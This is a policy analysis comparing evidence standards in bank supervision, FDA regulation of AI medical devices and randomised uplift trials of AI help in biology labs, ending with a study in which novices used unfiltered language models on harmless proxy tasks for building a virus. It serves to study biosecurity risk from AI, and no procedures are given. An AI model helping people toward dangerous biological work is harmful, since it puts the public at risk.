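A practice must be both imprudent and harmful to count as unsafe or unsound. A bank that lends carefully and then loses heavily in a recession has not broken the rule. Some commenters wanted the agencies to drop the requirement of imprudence. The agencies refused because banks could then be faulted merely for taking risks, which is a large part of their business.

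The biggest change from Horne is that material harm must be "likely", not just possible. Commenters suggested thresholds such as 10 percent or 51 percent. The agencies rejected these, explaining in the Federal Register (2026) that a number would imply more precision than anyone can achieve in estimating the probability of future events. They also would not commit to "more likely than not". The harm only has to be more than "speculative or merely possible", which leaves examiners a lot of room to disagree.

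The agencies also declined to set a time limit, which may matter more than the lack of a percentage. Suppose a practice has a 2 percent chance of causing serious losses each year. The chance that it does so within n years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18 percent over ten years and passes 50 percent in the 35th year. Whether the practice is likely to cause serious losses therefore depends on the period considered. The agencies said the right period would depend on how certain and how large the harm was.

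Examiners must base their findings on "objective facts and sound reasoning" and explain them to the bank, but they need not supply figures. The agencies declined to write a burden of proof into the rule. This omission matters mostly for findings that examiners issue without a hearing, because the Administrative Procedure Act already supplies a burden of proof at formal hearings.

Even at a hearing, the degree of proof is separate from the likelihood of harm. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance, based on the evidence, that a bank's borrowers are as weak as examiners believe. Suppose also that if they are that weak, the bank has a 60 percent chance of serious losses. If 60 percent counts as likely, the agency has shown by a preponderance of the evidence that the bank's lending is likely to cause harm. But the overall chance of harm through these borrowers is 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6).

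The larger, riskier or more complex a bank is, the smaller the relative harm that the agencies will treat as material. The agencies had planned to apply the definition to individual bankers too, but dropped the idea when commenters pointed out a flaw. If a loan officer's carelessness lost $50 million at a bank with $20 billion of capital, the loss would be 0.25 percent of its capital and might not be material, so the officer could escape punishment and do the same at a smaller bank.

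The rule sets a lower standard for a matter requiring attention, a formal finding that a bank must correct a problem. Examiners can issue one if an imprudent practice "could reasonably be expected to" cause material harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. They can also issue one for a violation of banking law, though the agencies intend to do so only for substantive violations, such as repeated ones or self-dealing by insiders. A bank's failure to fix the problem is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. For lesser weaknesses, examiners may offer only an informal observation, which they cannot escalate merely because the bank ignores it.

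### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, is a good test of these definitions because people now know what went wrong. It held about $90 billion of long-term bonds that it planned to keep until they matured. A one-percentage-point rise in long-term interest rates lowered their market value by about 6 percent, or roughly $5.5 billion. The bank had about $16 billion of capital, so a three-point rise would have wiped out nearly all of it on paper.

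Accounting rules let the bank leave these losses out of its reported capital as long as it did not sell the bonds. But more than 90 percent of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. After the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on other bonds, they took out $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

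In January 2022, an examiner could have called the bank's position imprudent but would have struggled to show that serious harm was likely. Federal Reserve officials had just forecast that their main interest rate would end the year at about 0.9 percent. By June they expected 3.4 percent, which made large losses on the bonds much easier to predict. Even then, a run by depositors was only a possibility. By the end of the year the losses were about $15 billion, and the examiner could have argued that material harm had already happened.

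The lower bar would have allowed earlier action. The OCC and FDIC maintain that a large rise in rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022, so a bank's vulnerability to one could have justified a matter requiring attention. This seems right. But Silicon Valley Bank was a member of the Federal Reserve System, so the new rule would not have covered it, and its supervisors already had dozens of findings open when it failed.

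Michelle Bowman (2026), in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, announced the first results of an independent review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The review found that Federal Reserve staff knew, or should have known, about the bank's main vulnerabilities (Times of Oman, *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 2026). Bowman said they had known for at least nine months (EconoTimes, *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*, 2026). The initial report contains little new evidence. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes it as an assessment of three earlier government reviews.

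People draw opposite lessons from this record. A Federal Reserve governor argued in a speech that supervisors had lost their focus on material financial risks and that more findings do not mean better supervision. In *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, Appel (2026) blames earlier decisions by the Federal Reserve's board for the conditions that led to the failure.

The Federal Reserve's first review of Silicon Valley Bank, published in April 2023, found that supervisors did not grasp how serious the bank's weaknesses were and acted too slowly on the ones they had found. Some staff also described pressure to meet a higher burden of proof before reaching a conclusion, although no formal policy required it. The case therefore doesn't clearly support a stricter standard. Concentrating on large risks would probably have helped, but demanding more evidence about each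 one might have caused further delay.

### Rare but severe harms

Several commenters objected that "likely" would stop supervisors from dealing with harms that are improbable but very large. Suppose a bank with $1 billion of capital is considering two imprudent practices. One has a 60 percent chance of losing $100 million, an expected loss of $60 million. The other has a 5 percent chance of losing $5 billion, an expected loss of $250 million. Horne's wording would have covered both, but the second is harder to describe as "likely" to cause material harm, even though its expected loss is larger and it could destroy the bank.

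The agencies replied that "likely" strikes the right balance, because without it examiners could build a case from a chain of things that might go wrong. They also pointed to the lower standard for matters requiring attention.

The rule's clause about the insurance fund offers a better answer. Under it, a practice must be likely to present a material *risk* of loss, but the loss itself need not be likely. The agencies give the example of a bank with no adequate plan for raising cash in an emergency. This might do no harm in normal times, but it makes the bank more likely to fail under stress. A practice with a 5 percent chance of destroying the bank could arguably also qualify.

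How much this clause helps will depend on how examiners use it. The OCC accepts that the narrower standard for matters requiring attention could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, lead to bank failures. It thinks this is unlikely because examiners will concentrate on the most important risks.

### The Federal Reserve's position

The Federal Reserve did not join the rule. In October 2025 it published supervisory principles, which Bowman described in a speech on the Bank for International Settlements website. Under these principles, examiners will issue matters requiring attention only for deficiencies that could materially affect a firm's financial condition, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Changes Supervisory Operating Principles*.

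The Federal Reserve is also reviewing its open findings and plans to downgrade those that do not meet the new test to nonbinding observations, according to JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026). Bowman has said her staff will still issue findings about nonfinancial risks where appropriate, FindKnowDo's *Fed Vice Chair Details Plan to Tailor Bank Regulation and Supervision* reports. She still cited the Silicon Valley Bank review in testimony about the overhaul on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

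The principles are instructions to staff, so they do not change what the Federal Reserve must prove at a hearing. That still depends on the statute and on how courts read Horne's definition. The same lending practice could therefore be subject to different legal tests at two banks with different supervisors.

### Harm to people outside the company

In banking law, safety and soundness covers the bank's finances and the insurance fund. The agencies declined to include consumer harm unless it breaks a law or also threatens the bank, and they treated danger to the financial system as a separate subject. A supervisor who keeps a bank solvent still protects many depositors and borrowers, who often suffer when a bank fails.

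The link between a company's financial health and the harm it does to others is much weaker for an AI developer than for a bank. A developer could be very profitable while its model helps criminals defraud thousands of people, just as Gulf Federal could have overcharged its borrowers without endangering itself. Lawsuits might make the developer pay for some of the harm, but victims often could not trace their losses to a particular model, and a company cannot pay more than it owns.

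Anyone adapting the standard to AI, including those who propose bank-like supervision of developers, would have to rewrite most of it. The law could refer to harms to outsiders, such as deaths, serious injuries or property damage above a fixed amount, instead of the bank's financial condition. It would have to measure these harms in absolute terms, not relative to the developer's size, because a hundred deaths are just as material when the developer is large.

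The insurance fund's clause is a better model than the word "likely" for how probable a harm must be. Under a standard based on that clause, a regulator might have to show that a practice creates a material risk of one of the named harms. This would cover a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe, though people would still argue about whether the evidence supported 1 percent or 0.001 percent.

The requirement of imprudence is harder to apply to AI. Bankers have had centuries to learn which kinds of lending go wrong, while AI developers have had a few years and still disagree about basic precautions. If the law judged prudence by the industry's usual practice, a developer could defend itself by showing its competitors were equally careless. The OCC and FDIC guard against this by reserving the right to find a widespread practice imprudent. An AI regulator would need the same power, and would probably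 have to use it more often.

### Models that nobody can prove right

Banks use models to estimate which borrowers will default, how much a portfolio could lose and how long customers will leave their money in their accounts. Nobody can prove such a model right, because its accuracy depends on people's future behaviour. Supervisors therefore look at how a bank checks its models.

From 2011 to 2026, the main American guidance on checking banks' models was SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued together. It treated every model as a simplification that might contain errors or that staff might use for the wrong purpose.

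SR 11-7 called for independent validation, in which people who neither built the model nor depended on its results would examine its theory, data and assumptions. It also called for "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who know enough to find the faults, have a reason to look for them and have enough standing for managers to listen. Lastly, the bank should keep comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes. If the checks revealed weaknesses, it could restrict the model's use or add a margin for error.

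Silicon Valley Bank shows why banks' models need checking. In April 2022, its model was giving worrying results for interest-rate risk. The bank changed the model to assume that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the measured risk even though its bonds and deposits were the same. A capable reviewer would have asked for evidence that customers would stay. Comparing the assumption with outcomes would also soon have raised doubts, since deposits fell during the rest of the year.

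### The Basel backtest

Supervisors turned the comparison with outcomes into a precise test for one type of model. Banks that trade bonds, shares and currencies calculate a figure called value-at-risk. At the 99 percent level, it is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, introduced a backtest of these figures.

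The bank looks back over 250 trading days, about a year, and counts the exceptions, meaning days when it lost more than the model's figure. An accurate model should produce 2.5 on average, but luck makes the number vary. If exceptions are independent, the chance of exactly k of them is

C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The Committee divided the results into three bands. Up to four exceptions is green, five to nine is yellow, and ten or more is red. The formula gives the chance that an accurate model lands in each band, and replacing 0.01 and 0.99 gives the chances for models that underestimate the risk:

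| True share of days with an exception | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (accurate) | 89.2 percent | 10.8 percent | under 0.1 percent |
| 2 percent | 43.9 percent | 53.1 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 3 percent | 12.8 percent | 65.1 percent | 22.1 percent |
| 5 percent | 0.5 percent | 19.0 percent | 80.5 percent |

An accurate model almost never reaches the red band, so ten exceptions are strong evidence that something is wrong. A green result is much weaker evidence that the model is right, because a model that produces exceptions at twice the rate it should still gets a green result 44 percent of the time. Supervisors could catch more bad models by starting the yellow band at three exceptions, but they would then flag about 46 percent of the accurate ones.

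The Committee handled this uncertainty by raising a bank's capital requirement gradually as exceptions accumulated, while letting the bank continue trading. Under the 1996 standard, a bank had to hold capital of at least three times its average value-at-risk over the previous 60 days. The multiplier rose to 3.4 at five exceptions, 3.85 at nine, and 4 at ten, where the red band began. If the average was $100 million, the requirement rose from $300 million to $340 million after the fifth exception and to $400 million after the tenth.

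The burden of proof also changed with the count. In the green band, supervisors generally had no reason to question the model. In the yellow band, the bank had to show that its model was basically sound, perhaps by explaining that markets had been unusually volatile. In the red band, supervisors presumed that the model was faulty. A regulator could treat AI developers similarly, letting them operate at first but requiring them to justify themselves once failures exceeded their predictions.

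The backtest counts a loss one dollar over the limit the same as a loss a billion dollars over it. Exceptions also tend to cluster during a crisis, so the formula's assumption that they are independent is only approximate. The most serious weakness is that the test only works for events common enough to count. The Basel rules for loans use a 99.9 percent level over a whole year. If the model is accurate, losses would exceed that level about once in a thousand years, and no bank has enough history to check that.

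Likewise, an AI developer could predict how often its model will refuse harmless requests, or how often a filter will miss a known type of attack, and compare the prediction with a large sample every week, but it could not do this for a catastrophe that it hopes will never happen. A bank also learns its trading losses every evening, whereas a developer may never find out that someone used its model to do harm.

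### What replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 letter with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) (SR 26-2). They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion of assets. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes the approach as based on materiality, so that banks concentrate their checks on the models that matter most.

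The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. At a bank under the OCC or FDIC, an examiner who finds a badly checked model must therefore show that it breaks a banking law or that the bank's imprudence could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. Otherwise, the bank may receive only an informal observation.

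The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to exclude simple arithmetic, fixed rules and software with no statistical or economic basis, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, so it applies to a machine-learning model that predicts loan defaults.

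The agencies' guidance on model risk does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision. The agencies left both out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's version, quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about both.

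Banks could apply independent review and effective challenge to a chatbot without much change, but comparison with outcomes is harder. A loan-default model predicts whether a borrower will repay, and the bank eventually learns whether the prediction was right. When a chatbot summarises a loan application, someone must decide what counts as an error and then read enough summaries to count the errors.

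## AI medical devices: a legal evidence standard already applied to AI

American law treats software with a medical purpose as a medical device, like a pacemaker, so a company must usually satisfy the FDA before it can sell AI that diagnoses disease. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. These devices are the best examples so far of trained models held to a legal standard of proof.

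### Reasonable assurance from valid scientific evidence

The standard for devices is "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". Under this standard, a device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as directed. It is effective if it will give clinically significant results to a significant portion of its target patients. The manufacturer must prove both with what the FDA's regulations call "valid scientific evidence".

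Device law accepts more kinds of evidence than drug law does. It accepts well-controlled trials, but also partially controlled studies, studies without matched controls, well-documented case histories and significant experience with a device already on sale. It does not accept isolated case reports or unsupported opinions. A device maker can therefore sometimes meet the standard without the kind of trial that a drug company would need.

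The device standard and reactor law both use the phrase "reasonable assurance," but they apply it differently. The FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks from the start, as it does for drugs, whereas the NRC may not accept less than adequate protection in exchange for a reactor's electricity.

The evidence a company must provide depends on the device's class. Most class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need no review before sale. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need full approval, which requires the company to prove safety and effectiveness directly. Most AI devices are in class II, between the two.

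### Clearance by similarity

A class II device usually reaches the market through 510(k) clearance. The company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the company must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference raises no new kind of safety question. More than 96 percent of AI devices took this route, according to American Hospital Association figures in the trade magazine 24x7.

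The maker of software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans might choose a competitor's cleared program as the predicate, run its own software on a few hundred stored scans that radiologists have already labelled, and show similar accuracy. That is useful evidence, but it does not show that patients do better when hospitals use either program. Some predicates also trace back to devices sold before 1976, when Congress introduced the present system, and nobody had to prove that those devices worked. In a 1996 case about a failed pacemaker wire, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a full approval.

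Judging each device by its similarity to an earlier one can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose the first device in a chain detects 87 percent of cases and each successor detects 2 percentage points fewer, so the fifth successor detects only 77 percent. If every company tests its device on 200 people with the disease, the gap between two results will typically vary by about 3 points by chance, so no single comparison would reliably reveal the decline. The FDA can guard against this by setting testing requirements for a whole type of device, as it has for eye-disease detectors.

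### A detector of diabetic eye disease

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. IDx-DR had no predicate, so the company used the De Novo route for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device and had to show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness directly.

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. The IDx-DR software checks photographs of the retina for more than mild damage. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs with one model of camera. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with this eye disease. The software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or being tested again in 12 months, and gives no recommendation if the photographs are too poor.

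Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and his colleagues tested the device on 900 people at ten primary care sites. They locked the software before the study began. Clinic staff with four hours of training took the photographs for the device to analyse. Specialist photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the software's results. The grades were the reference standard, the best available measure of who had the disease.

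The main analysis covered 819 people. Of the 198 who had the disease, the software caught 173, a sensitivity of 87.4 percent. Of the 621 who did not, it correctly cleared 556, a specificity of 89.5 percent. The study's targets were 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. Sensitivity only narrowly exceeded its target, and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from about 82 to 91 percent, so the true figure could have been slightly below the target. The percentages leave out 33 people whom the experts could grade but the software could not.

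A positive result is more likely to be correct where the disease is common. The researchers recruited extra people at high risk, so about 24 percent of the sample had the disease and 73 percent of positive results were correct. At a clinic where only 10 percent have it, the software would flag about 182 of every 1,000 people, only 87 of whom would have it. These false alarms are tolerable because each usually leads to only one eye examination. A missed case is worse because the patient may wait a year for the next test.

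The study had no control group, and nobody measured whether the device prevented blindness. Testing accuracy was still reasonable because earlier trials had shown that timely treatment saves sight.

The narrow use made all of this possible. With one camera and one group of patients, the researchers could recruit a sample that resembled real use. Each answer was either right or wrong, and experts could check it by taking better pictures. Doctors also knew the consequences of each kind of mistake. The FDA advised against using the device outside these limits, for example on pregnant women, whose eye disease can worsen quickly.

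IDx-DR could then serve as a predicate for other detectors, such as EyeArt. EyeArt's maker still ran its own prospective study before the FDA cleared the device in 2020, so clearance by similarity does not always mean weak evidence.

### Approving updates in advance

A company normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software that its makers want to keep improving. A predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the original device, lets the company make the changes it describes without another review. The first such plans appeared in 2020, before Congress had authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

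The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will test them, what results they must achieve and what new risks they might bring. For example, the maker of an eye-disease detector might want to support a second camera. It could agree to photograph a set number of patients with both cameras and to release the update only if sensitivity stays above 85 percent. If the update passes, the company can release it without asking again. The plan would not let it add a test for glaucoma.

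A competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with a later update. This prevents a series of small updates from weakening the standard other companies must meet.

With such a plan, the FDA approves a test before anyone knows the result. That works if the company can foresee the change and the test measures what matters. The device makers' association AdvaMed (2024) argued that existing rules, including these plans, were sufficient for AI and that the FDA could adapt the plans for generative AI. The plans are harder to apply to a device built on another company's model, because the supplier may change the model for reasons unrelated to medicine.

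### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance. It sets no expectations for evidence and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington concludes that the FDA does not intend to create a separate standard of evidence for these devices.

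Sources disagree on whether any such device is already on the market. The Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised one. Innolitics, a consultancy, says in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the agency cleared an UpDoc product containing a language model in December 2025. The two may be using different definitions. The FDA counts a device as generative if generative AI is "integral" to its output or function, and Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversation wrapped around a fixed medical protocol.

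The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence ranges from giving general information, to directing someone to do something, to acting with or without a clinician's supervision. Among the FDA examples that Innolitics reports, suggesting a cream for poison ivy is low-risk, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk, even though the software only supplies information.

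Companies could not lower the risk category just by choosing softer words. An output can direct action without containing "recommend" or "should", as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains. A conversation may also begin with general information and become more directive.

#### Testing before sale

The FDA recognises that the method used for IDx-DR may not work for generative AI. Testers have usually run software on a representative sample of inputs, but generative AI's range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to a passage quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The agency is therefore considering an approach inspired by how doctors qualify.

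The first part would be a set of benchmark tests on the finished device, rather than on the underlying model alone. The tests could cover ten areas, including whether the device recognises emergencies, calculates doses correctly, stays within its intended use and gives consistent answers when a question is rephrased. Any grader, including an AI model, would have to be independent of both the device company and the underlying model's developer. Public test questions are less reliable because the underlying model may have seen them in training.

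The second part, clinical confirmation, would check the device in more realistic conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes several options. A company could run the device on past patients' data, or on current patients while hiding its output from the people treating them. It could also ask clinicians to judge the device's answers, have trained actors play patients, or run a prospective study. The FDA would want more evidence for riskier devices, but might not always require a prospective study.

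The comparison with doctors has limits. A medical exam also covers only a sample of what a doctor will face, but examiners have seen how generations of people who passed went on to perform. Nobody has that experience with a new AI model, which may answer a hard question correctly and fail an easy one. The reference standard is also weaker where no single answer is correct. In those cases, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician, but clinicians often disagree, and there are no better photographs to check the answers against, as there were for IDx-DR.

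*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA does not discuss how companies should work out the requirements that a pass mark depends on. This problem is more basic than the choice of test and probably needs to be solved first, because a study without a target like IDx-DR's 85 percent cannot fail.

#### Monitoring after sale

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. For this monitoring, companies might repeat the benchmark tests regularly, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly supports the trade, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version on one group of patients. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device companies, which would save money under such a trade. Lenz points out that the FDA's device centre has offered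 a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

Monitoring finds common problems more reliably than rare ones. A device that held 100,000 conversations a month and made a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 10,000 would make about ten dangerous mistakes a month. If clinicians reviewed 500 random conversations each month and recognised every mistake they saw, they would have about a 5 percent chance of finding at least one in a given month. Over a year, their chance would rise to about 45 percent, but the device would have made about 120 dangerous mistakes. Reviewers can do better by concentrating on the riskiest conversations, but only if they can tell which those are.

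#### Confidential files on foundation models

Many device companies will build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another developer trained. They may know little about its training data or when it will change. The FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential master file, which device companies could cite with permission. According to Innolitics, the file might describe the model's design, the source of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, and the developer's commitments to announce updates.

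Drug regulation has a similar arrangement. The maker of a gel capsule can give the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug companies that buy the capsules, as the lawyer Brigid Bondoc explained to MedTech Dive. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device company would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. But developers have little reason to submit one voluntarily, since a developer that sells mostly to programmers and office workers may not think medical customers are worth the trouble.

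### What doctors and companies want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument concerns the burden of proof after a device is sold. A hospital can notice that a device has become less accurate but usually cannot see what the supplier changed.

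Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards were already too loose and that vendors did not always keep their products working well. When the FDA asked in 2025 about monitoring AI devices, device companies told it to use its existing rules instead of adding new ones.

Industry's objections to the 2026 ideas are partly about proof. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria for placing a device on them. It also opposes testing for general "competency" and would rather have companies show how well a device performs particular tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and where it is unreliable. This position is closer to the IDx-DR study than the FDA's is. With general testing, a high average across ten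 areas could hide a dangerous weakness in one of them.

### What a general-purpose model lacks

Testing each task separately becomes expensive as the number of tasks grows. If a model had 100 medical uses and each needed a study as large as IDx-DR's, its developer would have to recruit 90,000 people and might replace the model before the last study ended. A company can avoid this by restricting a general-purpose model to one medical task and testing the result as a device. The evidence would then apply to that device, but not to the same model in an ordinary chatbot.

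IDx-DR's researchers could also check each of the device's answers against a more reliable one from a reading centre. Some claims about general-purpose models can be checked this way, such as the claim that a model calculates doses correctly. But no equivalent of a reading centre can determine whether a conversation about virology would have helped someone make a weapon.

Under the device standard, the FDA weighs benefits and risks that mostly affect the same patients. Someone who takes the eye test may gain an early diagnosis or suffer from a missed one. When a general-purpose model helps a criminal, the victims may never have used it, and the FDA's method offers no way to decide how many useful answers would justify the harm to them.

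## Laboratory trials of AI assistance: the nearest thing to a clinical trial

Researchers can't directly test whether a chatbot's virology advice would help someone make a weapon, but they can test whether it helps people do similar, harmless work. In an uplift trial, they give one group an AI model, leave another with ordinary resources, usually the internet, and compare how well the two groups do. The best trials assign people to the groups at random. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), "uplift" usually means the change in people's performance that comes from having the AI.

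Participants in most early trials had to write plans or find information. The few trials held in a laboratory were short or had at most ten people.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. In summer 2025, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally screen dangerous questions.

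Participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Staff told them what to achieve but not how.

The planned main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models managed this (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

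The individual tasks showed no significant differences either. Growing cells came closest to significance, with 68.8 percent succeeding with models and 55.3 percent without. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 6 percent of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7 percent against 62.5 percent) and statistically significant. But people chose whether to keep attending, so this comparison is not fully randomised.

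Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers had not included the pooled analysis in their original plan, so a drug regulator would probably see it as a reason to run another trial.

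This trial does well by the FDA's criteria for a well-controlled study. It had a control group, random assignment and well-defined outcomes, and the researchers registered their plan before they started. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group each came from, though participants knew whether they had a model. The researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the study ended, but they still did not know who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, provided some of the money and had a say in the design but no control over it.

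The trial's main weakness by drug-law standards is that it did not test a fixed product. Participants could switch freely between models from three developers, and two new models were added in August, so the result can't be attributed to any one model. The FDA would be unlikely to accept a drug trial in which patients chose among several drugs and the options changed partway through.

The result surprised biologists and skilled forecasters, who had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group would complete the core tasks. Without a trial, opinions like these would have been much of the evidence, as doctors' opinions were for Lutrexin.

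### Ruling out a doubling

When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group would succeed. About 75 people per group are enough to detect a gap that wide. Far fewer people succeeded, and detecting a difference between two small percentages takes many more participants.

Suppose 5 percent of novices succeed with the internet alone, and the question is whether a model doubles this to 10 percent. The researchers will accept a 5 percent chance of announcing an effect that does not exist and a 5 percent chance of missing a real doubling. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

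n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²,

where p is the success rate without the model and q the rate with it. The figure 1.645 appears twice, once for each kind of error, because 5 percent of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. The part in square brackets measures how much luck affects the results, and the bottom line is the square of the gap that the researchers want to detect.

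With p = 0.05 and q = 0.10, p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the squared gap is 0.0025. Each group therefore needs n = 10.82 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 595 people. That makes nearly 1,200 in total, roughly eight times as many as Active Site recruited. If the researchers accepted a 10 percent chance of missing a doubling, as Hong and colleagues did for the larger gap they expected, they would still need about 940 people in total.

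A small trial that finds no significant effect is weak evidence that there is none. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if the models had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of finding a significant difference.

Someone might think beforehand that the models were equally likely to double the odds or to do nothing. A trial like this one shows no significant effect 64 percent of the time if the models double the odds, and about 95 percent of the time if they do nothing. After such a result, the chance that the models double the odds is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95), or about 40 percent, only a little below the initial 50 percent. The exact counts slightly favoured the internet group, which would justify a somewhat lower figure. The same result from the 1,200-person trial would bring the chance down to 5 percent.

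The trial made very large effects unlikely. But to prove safety, a developer would have to show that the whole confidence interval lay below a limit on acceptable extra help, and nobody had set that limit in advance.

Developers could probably afford a larger trial. This one cost $1.9 million, according to one of its senior authors, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026). If costs rose in proportion, a trial with 1,200 people would cost about $15 million, half the lowest figure that Prasad and Makary give for a pivotal drug trial. Like the enzyme-pill makers, developers could hardly claim that such evidence was out of reach. The METR author considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since four people had to work on the trial for more than a year.

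### Why a newer model might do better

Some people read the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn only by doing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give another reason for the low success rate. They reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that the models had often given bad advice.

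They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces before joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having asked for the right pieces. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 12 out of 29 (41 percent) rather than 12 out of 56 (21 percent).

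If better advice had led all 60 people who asked for materials to the right choices, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable in the laboratory. But the researchers report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well show more uplift.

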